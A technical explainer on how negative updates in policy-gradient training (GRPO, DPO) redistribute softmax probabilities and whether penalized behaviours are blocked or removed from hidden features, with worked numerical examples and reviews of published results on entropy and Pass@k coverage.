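# What Negative Policy-Gradient Updates Change in a Softmax Model: Output Probabilities and Hidden Features

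## Softmax policies, penalties and hidden features

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, some procedure gives that output a numerical score called the reward, and an optimizer adjusts the model's parameters to make well-scored outputs more probable. When an output scores badly, the optimizer can take a step that makes it less probable. This step is called a negative update, or penalty. Developers of language models use penalties against wrong answers and unwanted habits, such as copying an answer that has leaked into the prompt.

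A penalty's effect on the output probabilities follows from simple arithmetic, but its effect inside the network is harder to establish. A network that has stopped producing an output may have lost the internal features that led to it, or it may still compute those features but no longer use them to produce it.

### From hidden state to probabilities

A policy is the model's probability distribution over its next output, given the context. The outputs are moves in a board game and tokens (words or pieces of words) in a language model. A language model writes a response by sampling one token, appending it to the context and sampling again, so the probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

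For each possible output the network computes a raw score, the logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

πᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

If a model assigns logits of 0, 2 and 3 to answers A, B and C of a multiple-choice question, the exponentials are 1, 7.39 and 20.09. They add up to 28.48, so the probabilities are about 3.5%, 26% and 70.5%. Only differences between logits matter, so adding 5 to all three leaves the probabilities unchanged. No probability reaches zero, however low its logit. Because the probabilities sum to one, any decrease in C's probability raises the combined probability of A and B by the same amount.

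A deep network is a stack of layers. Each layer transforms a vector of numbers (activations) and passes on the result, called its hidden state. We write h for the last hidden state. The output layer is a matrix W with one row per output, and it computes the logits as z = Wh, so each logit is the inner product of that output's row with h. In language models, W is also called the unembedding matrix.

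Suppose that h has only two entries for the multiple-choice question. The first measures how strongly the model's own working points to B, and its value here is 2. The second is 1 if the prompt contains a planted hint that the answer is C, and 0 otherwise. The rows of W are (0, 0) for A, (1, 0) for B and (0, 3) for C. With the hint, h = (2, 1) and the logits are the 0, 2 and 3 from above, so the model mostly answers C. Without the hint, h = (2, 0), the logits are 0, 2 and 0, and B gets 79%. Real hidden states have hundreds or thousands of entries, and a property such as "the prompt contains a hint" usually corresponds to a direction in the hidden space rather than a single entry.

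### What makes an update negative

Let the hint be false, so that B earns a reward of 1 and C earns 0. Training has to convert these rewards into changes of the parameters, written together as θ. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reduces a whole family of methods to one rule:

Δθ ∝ Ψ · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here a is the output the model sampled in context s, and Ψ is a number that scores the outcome. The gradient ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction in parameter space along which the log-probability of a rises fastest. A positive Ψ moves the parameters in that direction, which makes a more probable, and a negative Ψ moves them the opposite way.

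The logarithm comes from differentiating the objective to be maximized, the expected reward Σₐ π(a) r(a). The gradient is Σₐ r(a) ∇π(a). Since ∇π(a) = π(a) ∇ log π(a), this equals Σₐ π(a) r(a) ∇ log π(a), the average of r(a) ∇ log π(a) over the policy's own outputs. A trainer can therefore estimate the gradient by sampling outputs and scoring them.

With raw rewards as Ψ, these estimates are noisy, and there are no penalties if no reward is below zero. Most methods therefore subtract a baseline, such as the average reward in that context, to get the advantage. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the advantage as an action's expected return (the total reward that follows) minus the expected return of the policy's typical action in the same state. The update pushes an action's probability up if its advantage is positive and down if it is negative.

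A penalty therefore doesn't require a negative reward. An output that earns 0.5 when the policy averages 0.75 has an advantage of −0.25, so the optimizer lowers its probability.

According to the same textbook, however, a baseline is neither a penalty nor an extra reward, and it leaves the expected gradient unchanged if it does not depend on the sampled output. The baseline's contribution to that gradient is b Σₐ π(a) ∇ log π(a) = b ∇ Σₐ π(a), which is zero because the probabilities always sum to one. The two statements are compatible because this one concerns the average over many samples and the other a single step. Without a baseline, a step on the output that earned 0.5 raises its probability. Over many samples its logit still falls, because the updates on better outputs are larger and lower the logits of all other outputs. With the baseline, the step on that output is itself negative.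 The choice of baseline therefore determines which individual updates are penalties.

### How GRPO scores a group

The baseline can come from a second network that predicts the reward, as in proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used method. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics problems, does without the second network. It samples a group of responses to one prompt and scores each against the others:

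advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The table works this out for groups of four, with the standard deviation computed by dividing by four.

| Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 1.00, 0.33, 0.33, −1.67 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.58, 0.58, 0.58, −1.73 |
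| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | none |

All four responses in the top row have a positive reward, yet the last one receives the strongest push in its group, and that push is downward. The two rows below it contain only right and wrong answers, so the weights depend on the share p of the group that is correct. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) derives the general formula, in which each wrong answer has a weight of −p / √(p(1 − p)) = −√(p / (1 − p)). The penalty on an error therefore grows as the model succeeds more often. A lone wrong answer gets −1.73 in a group of four and would get −7.9 in a group of 64, the size that *DeepSeekMath* used.

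Some variants skip the division by the standard deviation, or compare each response only with the average of the others. Both changes rescale the advantages without changing their signs, so they penalize the same responses with different strength.

When all responses in a group get the same reward, the group gives no training signal. The advantage formula would divide zero by zero, so *MDP-GRPO* (2026) adds a small constant to the standard deviation, which makes the result zero. *RePO* (2025) notes that this happens most on tasks that are too easy or too hard for the model. The training procedure in *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) leaves such samples out by collecting only responses with nonzero advantage in a buffer and updating the model only when the buffer holds a full batch. If all four responses fail, none of them gets a penalty, because GRPO pushes an answer down only when the same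 group contains a better one.

When the reward judges only the finished response, GRPO gives every token in that response the same advantage, so a penalty on a solution with nine correct steps and one mistake applies to all ten steps. GRPO also uses a limit from PPO that stops the penalty once a token's probability has fallen far enough below its value at sampling time. With the limit set at 20%, a token sampled at a probability of 50% is no longer penalized after it drops below 40%. The limit resets with each new batch and has no effect on the batch's first gradient step, when the current and sampling probabilities are still equal. Deng and colleagues leave the limit out of their analysis for roughly that reason.

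### Penalties from preference pairs

The other common source of negative updates is direct preference optimization (DPO). Its training data are prompts with two responses each, one preferred (y⁺) and one rejected (y⁻). Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, gives the loss for one pair as

−log σ( β log [π(y⁺) / π_ref(y⁺)] − β log [π(y⁻) / π_ref(y⁻)] )

where σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before DPO, and β is a positive constant. Lowering this loss raises the preferred response and lowers the rejected one. Both pushes carry the factor β(1 − a), where a is the value of the sigmoid. At the start the model equals its frozen copy, so a is ½. As the model separates the pair better than the copy did, a approaches 1 and both pushes fade. DPO has no explicit reward and no baseline, and a response gets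 a penalty because of its label.

The rejected responses also come from different sources. GRPO penalizes responses that a very recent version of the model has just sampled, so it is on-policy or nearly so. DPO usually trains on a dataset collected beforehand, which makes it off-policy, although on-policy versions exist. The rejected response in such a dataset may be one that the current model would hardly ever write. *DeepSeekMath* expresses both methods as a sum of log-probability gradients, with different coefficients and data sources. They are discussed together here because they share this form, but a result about one need not hold for the other. Machine unlearning, which tries to make a trained model forget something, also often relies on negative updates, as Ren points out.

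### Blocked or removed

Suppose that after some training, the model from the multiple-choice example answers B with 79% probability, with or without the hint. At least two changes could have produced this. The optimizer may have changed C's row of W from (0, 3) to (0, 0). The second number in h then still switches to 1 when the hint appears, but no logit depends on it. Alternatively, W may be unchanged and the earlier layers may no longer compute the second number, which stays at 0 whatever the prompt contains. Both models give exactly the same probabilities on this question, so we can't tell them apart from their answers to it.

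A feature is a property of the input or of the planned output that the hidden state represents, such as the presence of the hint. A behaviour is blocked if its features remain but no longer produce it, as in the model with the changed row. It is removed if the features no longer carry the information. Changing one entry of W back to 3 immediately restores the behaviour in the blocked model, whereas the model that lost the feature would have to learn to detect hints again. Intermediate cases are possible, since a feature can weaken without vanishing.

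Researchers use a probe to find out which case holds. A probe is a separate predictor trained to recover the feature from hidden states. A linear probe uses a weighted sum of the activations, and more flexible probes are small networks. If a probe of a given kind succeeds, the feature is decodable by that kind of probe. A linear probe would recover the hint in the blocked model by putting all its weight on the second number.

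A successful probe does not show that the model uses the feature. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), linear probes identified a concept that models had learned to withhold, even while the models worked on unrelated tasks. The paper interprets this as a lasting trace in the activations rather than as active use. A failed probe is also not proof that the feature is gone. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) make this point in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, and add that a feature's absence from the output is not enough evidence that the model has forgotten it. In their small networks, flexible predictors still picked up information about a feature whose contribution training had weakened.

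There are two views of what a penalty does to a network of this kind. On one, it mostly blocks the output and leaves the features behind it in place. On the other, its gradient also travels back through the network and changes the features themselves. The views part on four questions:

- How does a single penalty divide between the output layer W and the hidden state h?
- Which layers change, and do the late ones take most of the change?
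- Can a probe still read the feature once the output has gone silent?
- Does the behaviour return when training continues?

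## Where the probability goes after one penalty

On either view, the penalty's gradient passes through the softmax to the logits before it reaches W, h or any earlier layer. The gradient at the logits depends only on the current probabilities, so we can calculate it as if the logits were free parameters that the optimizer could set independently. A real network can change its logits only through W or h, so changing one logit usually changes others, but the gradient at the logits is the same.

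### The step on the logits

Write p_b for the probability of output b in a fixed context. The log-probability of the sampled output a is z_a minus the logarithm of Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). Its derivative is 1 − p_a with respect to a's own logit and −p_b with respect to the logit of any other output b. The optimizer moves each logit by the learning rate times the advantage times this derivative. For a negative advantage, let s be the learning rate times the size of the advantage (from here on, s is this step size and no longer the context). Then

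Δz_a = −s(1 − p_a)

Δz_b = +s·p_b, for every other output b

The multiple-choice model that follows a false hint gives A, B and C probabilities of 3.5%, 26% and 70.5%. A penalty on C with s = 1 lowers C's logit by 0.295 and raises B's by 0.26 and A's by 0.035. The new probabilities are about 4%, 37% and 58.5%.

The increases and the decrease always cancel, since the other probabilities add up to 1 − p_a. Li (2025) derives the step in this form for advantages of either sign in *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*. *Distillation as Probability Transport* (2026) derives the same step for on-policy distillation, in which a model learns from a teacher on outputs the model sampled itself. The paper adds that ratio clipping, which PPO and GRPO both use, can limit the size of the step but does not change its direction.

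The rule predates its use on language models. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly picks one of several actions, without any context, and receives a reward. The gradient bandit algorithm stores one number per action, turns these numbers into probabilities with a softmax, and updates them after each reward. In *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024), the number for the chosen action a changes by η(1 − π(a))(R − B), where η is the learning rate, R the reward and B a baseline, and the number for every other action b changes by −η·π(b)(R − B). When the reward is below the baseline, these are the two formulas above. *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* (2021) credits the algorithm to Sutton and Barto's 2018 textbook and uses an estimate of the average reward as the baseline. The numbers in a bandit are free parameters, so the formulas describe the whole update.

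The size of the step depends on how likely the penalized output a was. Li computes the length of the vector of logit changes as s·√(1 − 2p_a + K), where K = Σⱼ pⱼ² is the chance that two independent samples from the policy are identical. K ranges from 1/n, when n outputs are equally likely, to 1, when a single output has all the probability. The length approaches its maximum of √2·s when a has almost no probability and another output has nearly all of it. It shrinks to zero as p_a approaches 1.

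Li presents this as a self-regulating property that keeps confident policies stable, but it also means that a single penalty has the least effect on the mistakes the model is most confident in. If a wrong output has a probability of 99% and there is one alternative, a small penalty lowers that probability by only about 0.0002·s, compared with 0.25·s when the wrong output has a probability of 50%.

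*Anchored Policy Optimization* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) and *Beyond the Sampled Token* (Peng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) write the logit change of an alternative k as proportional to p_a·p_k. This is the derivative of the probability p_a, whereas the policy gradient uses the derivative of its logarithm. Both versions divide the push among the alternatives in the same proportions, but the product has an extra factor of p_a, so penalties on rare outputs would barely change the logits. In GRPO, this factor cancels because the objective divides the current probability by the probability at sampling time. A sampled output with a probability of 0.001 therefore gets nearly the full push of s on its logit.

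### Why the shift goes beyond renormalization

If the optimizer lowered z_a and left every other logit unchanged, the softmax would multiply all other probabilities by the same factor, so their odds against each other would stay the same. This is plain renormalization, which we might expect from a penalty on one output.

The actual step also raises the other logits, and by unequal amounts. The odds of b against c are exp(z_b − z_c), so the step multiplies them by

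exp( s(p_b − p_c) )

If b is more likely than c, this factor is greater than one. With p_b = 0.60, p_c = 0.10 and s = 1, the odds of b against c go from 6 to 9.9. The update favours b because b was already more likely, even though the reward concerned only a and gave no evidence on whether b is better than c.

An output's probability can fall even when its logit rises, because all the probabilities must sum to one. Wang and colleagues describe unlikely alternatives as receiving negligible updates, which is true of the logits, but these alternatives often lose probability.

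### The threshold for gaining probability

A standard approximation shows which outputs lose. For small logit changes, as *F-GRPO* (2026) sets out in an appendix, the probability of output b changes by

Δp_b ≈ p_b ( Δz_b − Σⱼ pⱼ Δzⱼ )

An output gains if its logit rises by more than the probability-weighted average of all logit changes. For a penalty on a, that average is s(K − p_a): each output contributes s·pⱼ², which sums to s·K, and a contributes a further −s·p_a. Inserting this gives

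Δp_b ≈ s·p_b (p_b + p_a − K), for every other output b

Δp_a ≈ −s·p_a (1 − 2p_a + K)

The first expression gives the threshold rule that b gains probability only if p_b is greater than K − p_a. The second expression is negative unless p_a is 0 or 1, because 1 − 2p_a + K equals (1 − p_a)² plus the squares of the other probabilities.

Suppose a is the most likely output. K is an average of the probabilities, weighted by the probabilities themselves, so it can't exceed the largest of them, p_a. K − p_a is therefore zero or negative, and every other output gains probability.

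If a is rare, the threshold is close to K. The top output exceeds it, because its probability is at least K, but in a peaked distribution few other outputs do. Suppose the top output has probability q and the penalty falls on some other output a. Then K is greater than q², while p_a + p_b is at most 1 − q for any remaining output b. Once q² reaches 1 − q, at q ≈ 0.62, a small penalty on a therefore lowers the probability of every output except the top one. Language models often give a single next token more than about 62% of the probability, for instance in the middle of a word or a stock phrase.

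The quantity p_b + p_a − K also appears in work on rewards. In *ExPO*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) examine how an update on one response affects another, assuming that the logits have orthogonal gradients of equal length, which is equivalent to treating them as free parameters. They conclude that the cross-effects become negligible when the sampled response is unlikely. The threshold rule doesn't support this for peaked distributions, because as p_a goes to zero, the change in log p_b tends to s(p_b − K), which is zero only when p_b = K.

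### One penalty on four outputs

The table uses four outputs with probabilities 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05, and a step size of 1. The squared probabilities sum to K = 0.435. The first row gives the starting probabilities, and the next four give the exact probabilities after a penalty on each output in turn. In the last two rows, the penalized output loses just as much probability, but the others gain it through renormalization alone.

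| Penalized output | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.600 | 0.250 | 0.100 | 0.050 |
| 4 | 0.708 | 0.208 | 0.072 | 0.013 |
| 3 | 0.725 | 0.213 | 0.027 | 0.035 |
| 2 | 0.795 | 0.086 | 0.080 | 0.038 |
| 1 | 0.454 | 0.362 | 0.125 | 0.059 |
| 4, renormalization only | 0.624 | 0.260 | 0.104 | 0.013 |
| 1, renormalization only | 0.454 | 0.341 | 0.137 | 0.068 |

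The penalty on output 4 changes the logits by +0.60, +0.25, +0.10 and −0.95. Only output 1 exceeds the threshold of 0.435 − 0.05 = 0.385. Output 4 loses 3.7 percentage points, output 2 loses more than that (4.2 points), and output 3 loses 2.8. Output 1 gains the combined 10.8 points, nearly three times output 4's loss.

Suppose output 2 is the correct answer and the other three are wrong. The penalty on output 4 then targets a wrong answer, but it makes the correct answer less likely and the most common error more likely. A penalty on output 1 instead raises the correct answer's probability from 25% to 36%. In relative terms, output 2 gains 45%, output 3 gains 25% and output 4 gains 19%.

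The approximate rule gets every sign in the table right, but its magnitudes are inaccurate at a step size of s = 1. It predicts that output 4 would lose 0.067, which is more than its entire probability. At s = 0.1 the approximation and the exact result agree to within 0.0005. With very large steps, even the signs can be wrong. If the probabilities are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, a penalty on the top output with s = 5 changes them to about 0.013, 0.935 and 0.052, so the third output loses probability although the rule predicts a gain. Its logit rises, but the second output's logit rises so much more that the second output ends up with most of the probability.

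The penalty on output 4 lowers entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, from 1.03 to 0.81, and the penalty on output 1 raises it to 1.15. *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization* (2026) finds the same general pattern, in which penalties on "peak" tokens tend to increase entropy and penalties on "valley" tokens tend to reduce it. The paper proves that a small penalty on the most likely token never reduces entropy, but it gives an exception to the general pattern for a token just below the top. With probabilities of 0.14, 0.46 and 0.40 and a penalty on the last, K is about 0.391, so both other outputs are above the threshold and gain probability. Most of the gain goes to the output that already had 0.46, though, and entropy falls slightly. The paper calls such cases rare in practice.

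Peng and colleagues' training method strengthens a penalty only when the sampled token was the model's most probable token. They argue that strengthening all penalties would also strengthen the ones on lower-ranked tokens that sharpen the distribution.

### Guarantees and trends

The name "squeezing effect" comes from *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024), which analyses a single penalty in a multi-class classifier. The classifier has an output layer W on top of a fixed feature vector, and the optimizer changes only W. This moves the logits exactly as in the formulas above, with a step size equal to the learning rate times the squared length of the feature vector. A small learning rate can therefore produce a large step if the feature vector is long. The proof covers only output probabilities because the features are fixed.

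Ren and Sutherland prove that a step of any size always lowers the probability of the penalized output a and raises that of the most likely other output. The step multiplies a's probability by exp(−s(1 − p_a)) and the probability of each other output b by exp(s·p_b). The softmax then divides every result by the probability-weighted average of these factors. Output a loses probability because its factor is the smallest and therefore below the average, while the most likely other output gains because its factor is the largest and therefore above it. Whether the remaining outputs gain or lose depends on the whole distribution.

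Their remaining statements are trends:

- Likely outputs tend to gain and unlikely ones tend to lose.
- The more peaked the distribution, the more of the probability the top output collects, until all others lose.
- The effect is stronger when the penalized output was already unlikely.

Ren and Sutherland expect less likely outputs to start losing probability even when the distribution is only slightly uneven. The threshold rule qualifies this. For small steps, a penalty on output a lowers the probability of output b only if K is greater than p_a + p_b, and in a nearly flat distribution K is well below that sum. With probabilities of 0.28, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.22, for example, K is 0.252, while the two smallest probabilities already add up to 0.46. A penalty on the last output therefore raises all three others, and this holds even at s = 1. Ren and Sutherland also prove that on a uniform distribution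 the others gain equally.

The third trend in their account is that when the penalized output is less likely, the non-top outputs lose more and the top output gains more. The claim about the non-top outputs fits the rule, because a smaller p_a means a higher threshold. The claim about the top output fails in the four-output example, where the top output gains 19.5 points from a penalty on output 2 and only 10.8 from a penalty on output 4. It does hold relative to the penalized output's loss, since the top output gains 1.2 points for each point that output 2 loses and 2.9 for each point that output 4 loses.

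Ren and Sutherland also simulated the step with 50 classes, a random five-dimensional feature vector and a learning rate of 0.5. When all classes started near 2%, the penalized class lost much of its probability, which spread about evenly over the others. They then used a peaked distribution in which classes 5 to 11 were likely and class 11 was the most likely. Penalizing class 11 moved its probability mostly to classes 6, 9 and 10 and left the unlikely classes almost unchanged. Penalizing class 42, which had a probability of about 0.00001, sharply raised the probability of class 11 and lowered that of every other class, including 6, 9 and 10. The pattern was stronger with 1,000 classes, which they suggest may reflect a larger effective step.

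The last case is the extreme form of the table's second row. Class 42 had almost no probability to lose, so nearly all of the top class's gain had to come from the other classes. As p_a goes to zero, the step amounts to adding s·p_b to every logit, which sharpens the distribution around the most probable class and has little other effect. Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, reproduce this redistribution in the same kind of classifier and argue that DPO's penalties become harmful specifically when the rejected response is already very unlikely.

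### The average over the policy's own samples

A single penalty is one term in an average. In on-policy training the model also samples outputs that earn more than the baseline, and the updates on those push the other logits down. To see what survives, average the update on one logit over all outputs the policy might sample. With rewards r, a baseline m and average reward r̄ = Σⱼ pⱼrⱼ, the expected change in z_b, divided by the learning rate, is

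p_b(r_b − m) − p_b(r̄ − m) = p_b(r_b − r̄)

The first term comes from the samples of b itself. The second comes from the part of the update that b's logit receives whichever output the policy sampled. This part is p_b times the size of the advantage, and it raises the logit after a penalty and lowers it after a reward. The baseline cancels out of the result. *Beyond the Policy Gradient Theorem for Efficient Policy Updates in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2022) gives the same expected update, the action's probability times its advantage.

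With an exact baseline, m = r̄, the second term is zero because the part of the change that b's logit receives on every update averages to zero over all samples, including those of b. Only the first term remains. The updates on other outputs don't cancel among themselves, so they supply a share p_b of the expected change in b's logit, and the samples of b supply the remaining 1 − p_b. If b has a probability of 60%, then 60% of the expected change in its logit comes from updates on other outputs.

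The squeezing effect, however, does not cancel on average. Suppose output 4 in the example earns 0 and the other three earn 1, so the average reward is 1 − p_a = 0.95. The expected update is then the learning rate times p_b·p_a for each correct output, and the learning rate times −p_a(1 − p_a) for the wrong one. This is p_a times the single-penalty step with s equal to the learning rate, so the direction and the threshold are the same. Outputs 2 and 3 lose probability on average although they are correct, and output 1 gains. The expected reward still rises for small steps, because the wrong output loses probability and output 1 earns the same reward as outputs 2 and 3.

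Whether we attribute this effect to penalties or rewards depends on the baseline. With the exact baseline of 0.95, each correct output has an advantage of 0.05 and receives it as often as the policy samples that output, so the more likely ones grow faster. Peng and colleagues describe the effect of rewards this way. With a baseline of 1, correct outputs have no advantage, and the entire update comes from penalties on output 4, which raise the other outputs by unequal amounts. The expected change is the same with either baseline. Part of what the literature calls the squeezing effect is therefore a general property of policy gradients on softmax logits, and penalties are one way to produce it.

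The source of the samples also matters because the average includes the factor p_a. In an on-policy method, an output with a probability of 0.00001 is sampled and penalized about once in 100,000 samples, so the extreme case from the simulation contributes almost nothing to the expected update. A fixed preference dataset can contain such outputs at any frequency. Ren and Sutherland give this as one reason why DPO tends to work better on responses sampled from the current model.

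### When rewards and penalties meet in the same context

The terms s·p_b can cancel within a single group of samples, not only on average over many samples. GRPO's advantages sum to zero within each group, so if every answer is a single token, all the updates in a group apply to the same context and these terms cancel exactly. Each sampled output's logit then changes only according to its own advantages, and the logits of unsampled outputs don't change.

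The probabilities of outputs that were not sampled can still change through renormalization. Suppose a group of four samples contains output 1 twice, output 2 once and output 4 once, and that outputs 1, 2 and 3 are correct. The advantages are 0.58 for each correct sample and −1.73 for output 4. With a learning rate of 0.1, output 3 falls from 10% to about 9.3% even though its logit does not change, because the outputs that gained were much likelier than the one that lost. *F-GRPO* applies its version of the first-order formula to correct outputs that training did not sample, such as output 3.

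A similar exact result holds for DPO when the preferred and rejected responses share a context. DPO pushes the preferred response up and the rejected one down with equal strength, so the common terms cancel. The preferred token's logit rises, the rejected token's logit falls by the same amount, and no other logit changes. Ren and Sutherland note this cancellation and expect the squeezing effect to dominate when the contexts are dissimilar.

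Two responses to the same prompt share contexts only up to the first token where they differ, which comes early in longer responses. If several responses from a GRPO group pass through one context, the lift to the logits of tokens none of them sampled is proportional to the sum of those responses' advantages. A context that only a failed response reached gets the full single-penalty step, with no reward to offset it. In a wrong solution hundreds of tokens long, this happens at nearly every token. Many of these tokens were the model's most likely choice, and there the penalty spreads probability to the alternatives. Where the model sampled a less likely token, the penalty moves probability towards the most likely one. These shifts can add up over many steps, since penalties on different unlikely tokens all favour the same top token. Ren's section title "Positive Gradients Scatter, Negative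 Unite" summarizes the contrast with rewards.

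## What repeated penalties do to the remaining options

Training applies thousands of penalties, each starting from the probabilities left by the previous one. The table continues the four-output example with five consecutive penalties and a step size of 1. In the second row, every penalty falls on output 4. In the third row, each penalty falls on whichever output is most likely at that moment.

| | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Entropy |
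|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.600 | 0.250 | 0.100 | 0.050 | 1.03 |
| Five penalties on output 4 | 0.980 | 0.016 | 0.004 | 0.000 | 0.11 |
| Five penalties on the current top output | 0.272 | 0.342 | 0.291 | 0.094 | 1.30 |

Repeated penalties on output 4 push the probability of output 1 close to 1, with most of the increase coming from outputs 2 and 3. In the third row, a different output becomes the most likely and the distribution flattens. Researchers disagree about which row is closer to real training.

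### Evidence that penalties narrow the distribution

Some of the evidence that repeated penalties narrow the remaining options comes from training on preference data. Ren adds up the effects of single updates over a training run and checks the result in a two-gram model, where the next token depends only on the current one. In the DPO runs that Ren and Sutherland analyse, probability gathers on the sequence formed by taking the most likely token at every position. Those runs use a fixed dataset, so they resemble the second row of the table and don't show what happens when the model is penalized for outputs it sampled itself.

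Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPS*, apply the argument to GRPO. They start from the common observation that reinforcement learning on mathematics improves a model's first answer a lot, but expands the range of problems it can solve in many attempts much less. The usual measure is Pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, and Pass@k for a large k measures how many problems the model can solve in many attempts. Huo and colleagues attribute the gap between the gains in Pass@1 and large-k Pass@k to the squeezing effect.

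Their remedy alternates GRPO with short periods of imitation. They pick three of the eight responses the model wrote for each prompt, favouring those to which it assigned low probability, and train the model to make them more likely. The chosen responses can be wrong, since the aim is only to return probability to paths that have become unlikely. The imitation stage takes about two minutes for every 68 minutes of reinforcement learning.

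They tested this on two sizes of Qwen2.5-Math, a mathematics model from Alibaba, using three sizes of training set and five contest benchmarks, which gives 15 comparisons with GRPO for each model. On the model with 1.5 billion parameters, the method had a higher Pass@128 than GRPO in ten comparisons and tied in five. On the model with 7 billion, it was higher in six, lower in six and tied in three. Scores change in steps of 3.3 points, or one problem in a set of 30, so many of these differences are only one or two problems. The imitation stage took four steps per round at a learning rate a thousand times smaller than the GRPO stage's, and it is unclear whether such small steps could reshape the distribution much.

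The squeezing explanation does not easily account for all of these results. GRPO lowered the smaller model's Pass@128 in 11 of the 15 comparisons with the untrained model, but it raised the larger model's in all 15. Huo and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the smaller model starts with a sharper distribution, which GRPO then sharpens further.

Their theoretical argument does not help either, because the proof in their appendix contains a sign error. If the penalized token's logit falls and all other logits stay fixed, as the proof assumes, renormalization raises the probability of every other token. The sign error leads them to conclude that these probabilities fall.

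Wang and colleagues describe a loop that starts when rewarding one correct path lowers the logits of all others, including other correct ones. A later penalty raises them again, but in proportion to their current probability, so the logit of a correct token that has become rare barely rises. Once the token is too rare to appear in any batch, it is no longer rewarded. Wang and colleagues call this collapse irreversible. "Very slow to reverse" would be more accurate, because the expected update still raises the token's logit as long as the policy sometimes errs, although the difference hardly matters in practice at a probability of 0.00001.

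They propose anchored policy optimization to counter the loop. It changes only the updates on penalized tokens, adding a term to each penalty that raises the total probability of the original model's eight highest-ranked tokens, excluding the penalized one. On 1,000 mathematics problems, the next token of a reference solution was the model's top-ranked token 83.8% of the time and among its top eight 97.5% of the time. They infer that a collapse onto the top-ranked token would lose about 16% of valid steps. This estimate is probably too high, because a reference solution shows only one valid continuation, and the model's top-ranked token may have been another.

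If P is the total probability of the anchored tokens, the extra term lifts the logit of an anchored token k in proportion to

p_k (1 − P)

Because of the factor p_k, which also made recovery slow, the anchor barely raises the probability of a correct token at 0.00001, even if the original model ranked that token second. The term moves probability from tokens outside the anchored set to the set's most likely members.

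The method improved the results. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, averaged over five benchmarks, Pass@1 rose from 48.7% with GRPO to 50.7%. Pass@K (with K at 256 or 16, depending on the benchmark) rose from 76.6% to 78.1%; the untrained model scored 77.0%. Switching off only the anchor gave 48.9% and 76.3%, so the anchor accounts for the gain. GRPO's most striking loss was on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, where Pass@K fell from 55.1% to 43.8%. Anchoring recovered about three of those eleven points.

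But GRPO uses both rewards and penalties, so a loss of coverage under GRPO doesn't show that the penalties caused it. Wang and colleagues also ran a baseline that relies on negative samples. Its Pass@K was 77.4%, slightly higher than GRPO's, and its Pass@1 was nearly the same. If penalties were the main cause of the narrowing, we would expect this baseline to have lost more coverage than GRPO.

### Evidence that penalties keep options open

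That baseline comes from *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025), which trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 competition problems, with eight sampled responses per problem. One run updated the model only on correct responses, another only on incorrect ones, and others used both, with PPO or GRPO. The table gives Pass@1 and Pass@256 in percent on three test sets.

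| Training | MATH, k = 1 | MATH, k = 256 | AIME 2025, k = 1 | AIME 2025, k = 256 | AMC23, k = 1 | AMC23, k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
| Correct responses only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| Incorrect responses only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |

The model trained only with penalties became almost as accurate on the first attempt as the one trained with GRPO. It also kept its coverage, while the model trained only with rewards lost coverage on all three sets. Zhu and colleagues also found that entropy on held-out problems stayed close to the untrained model's level with penalties alone, fell quickly with rewards alone, and fell gradually with PPO and GRPO.

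According to the paper's abstract, the penalized model consistently improves on the base model for every k up to 256. At k = 256 this holds only for AIME 2025, where the gain is two problems out of 30. On the other two sets, the two models tie. The evidence is stronger that penalties alone raised first-attempt accuracy on MATH by 12 points without reducing coverage. Keeping the rewards at a tenth of their weight worked about as well, with 76.6% first-attempt accuracy and 96.7% coverage on MATH.

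In a second experiment, Zhu and colleagues used Qwen3-4B, which can answer directly or reason at length first, in what its developers call thinking mode. In thinking mode, it solves 94.5% of the MATH test problems on the first attempt. After training with thinking mode off, it reached 94.0% with penalties alone and 93.9% with GRPO, while rewards alone brought no improvement and lowered its scores on two of the test sets. They interpret this as a sign that rewards strengthen the currently dominant behaviour, whereas penalties let the model fall back on something else it learned earlier. But GRPO also uses rewards and did about as well as penalties alone, so the result shows that leaving out the penalties was harmful, not that using rewards was.

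Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, repeated the comparison on three models with a harder set of training problems. For comparison they used DAPO, a variant of GRPO. They confirm the effect on entropy, but find that penalties alone work on only one of the three:

- Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved with penalties alone, though less than with both kinds of update. Its Pass@32 was about equal to DAPO's.
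- DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had already learned to reason by imitating a stronger model, got worse with either kind alone.
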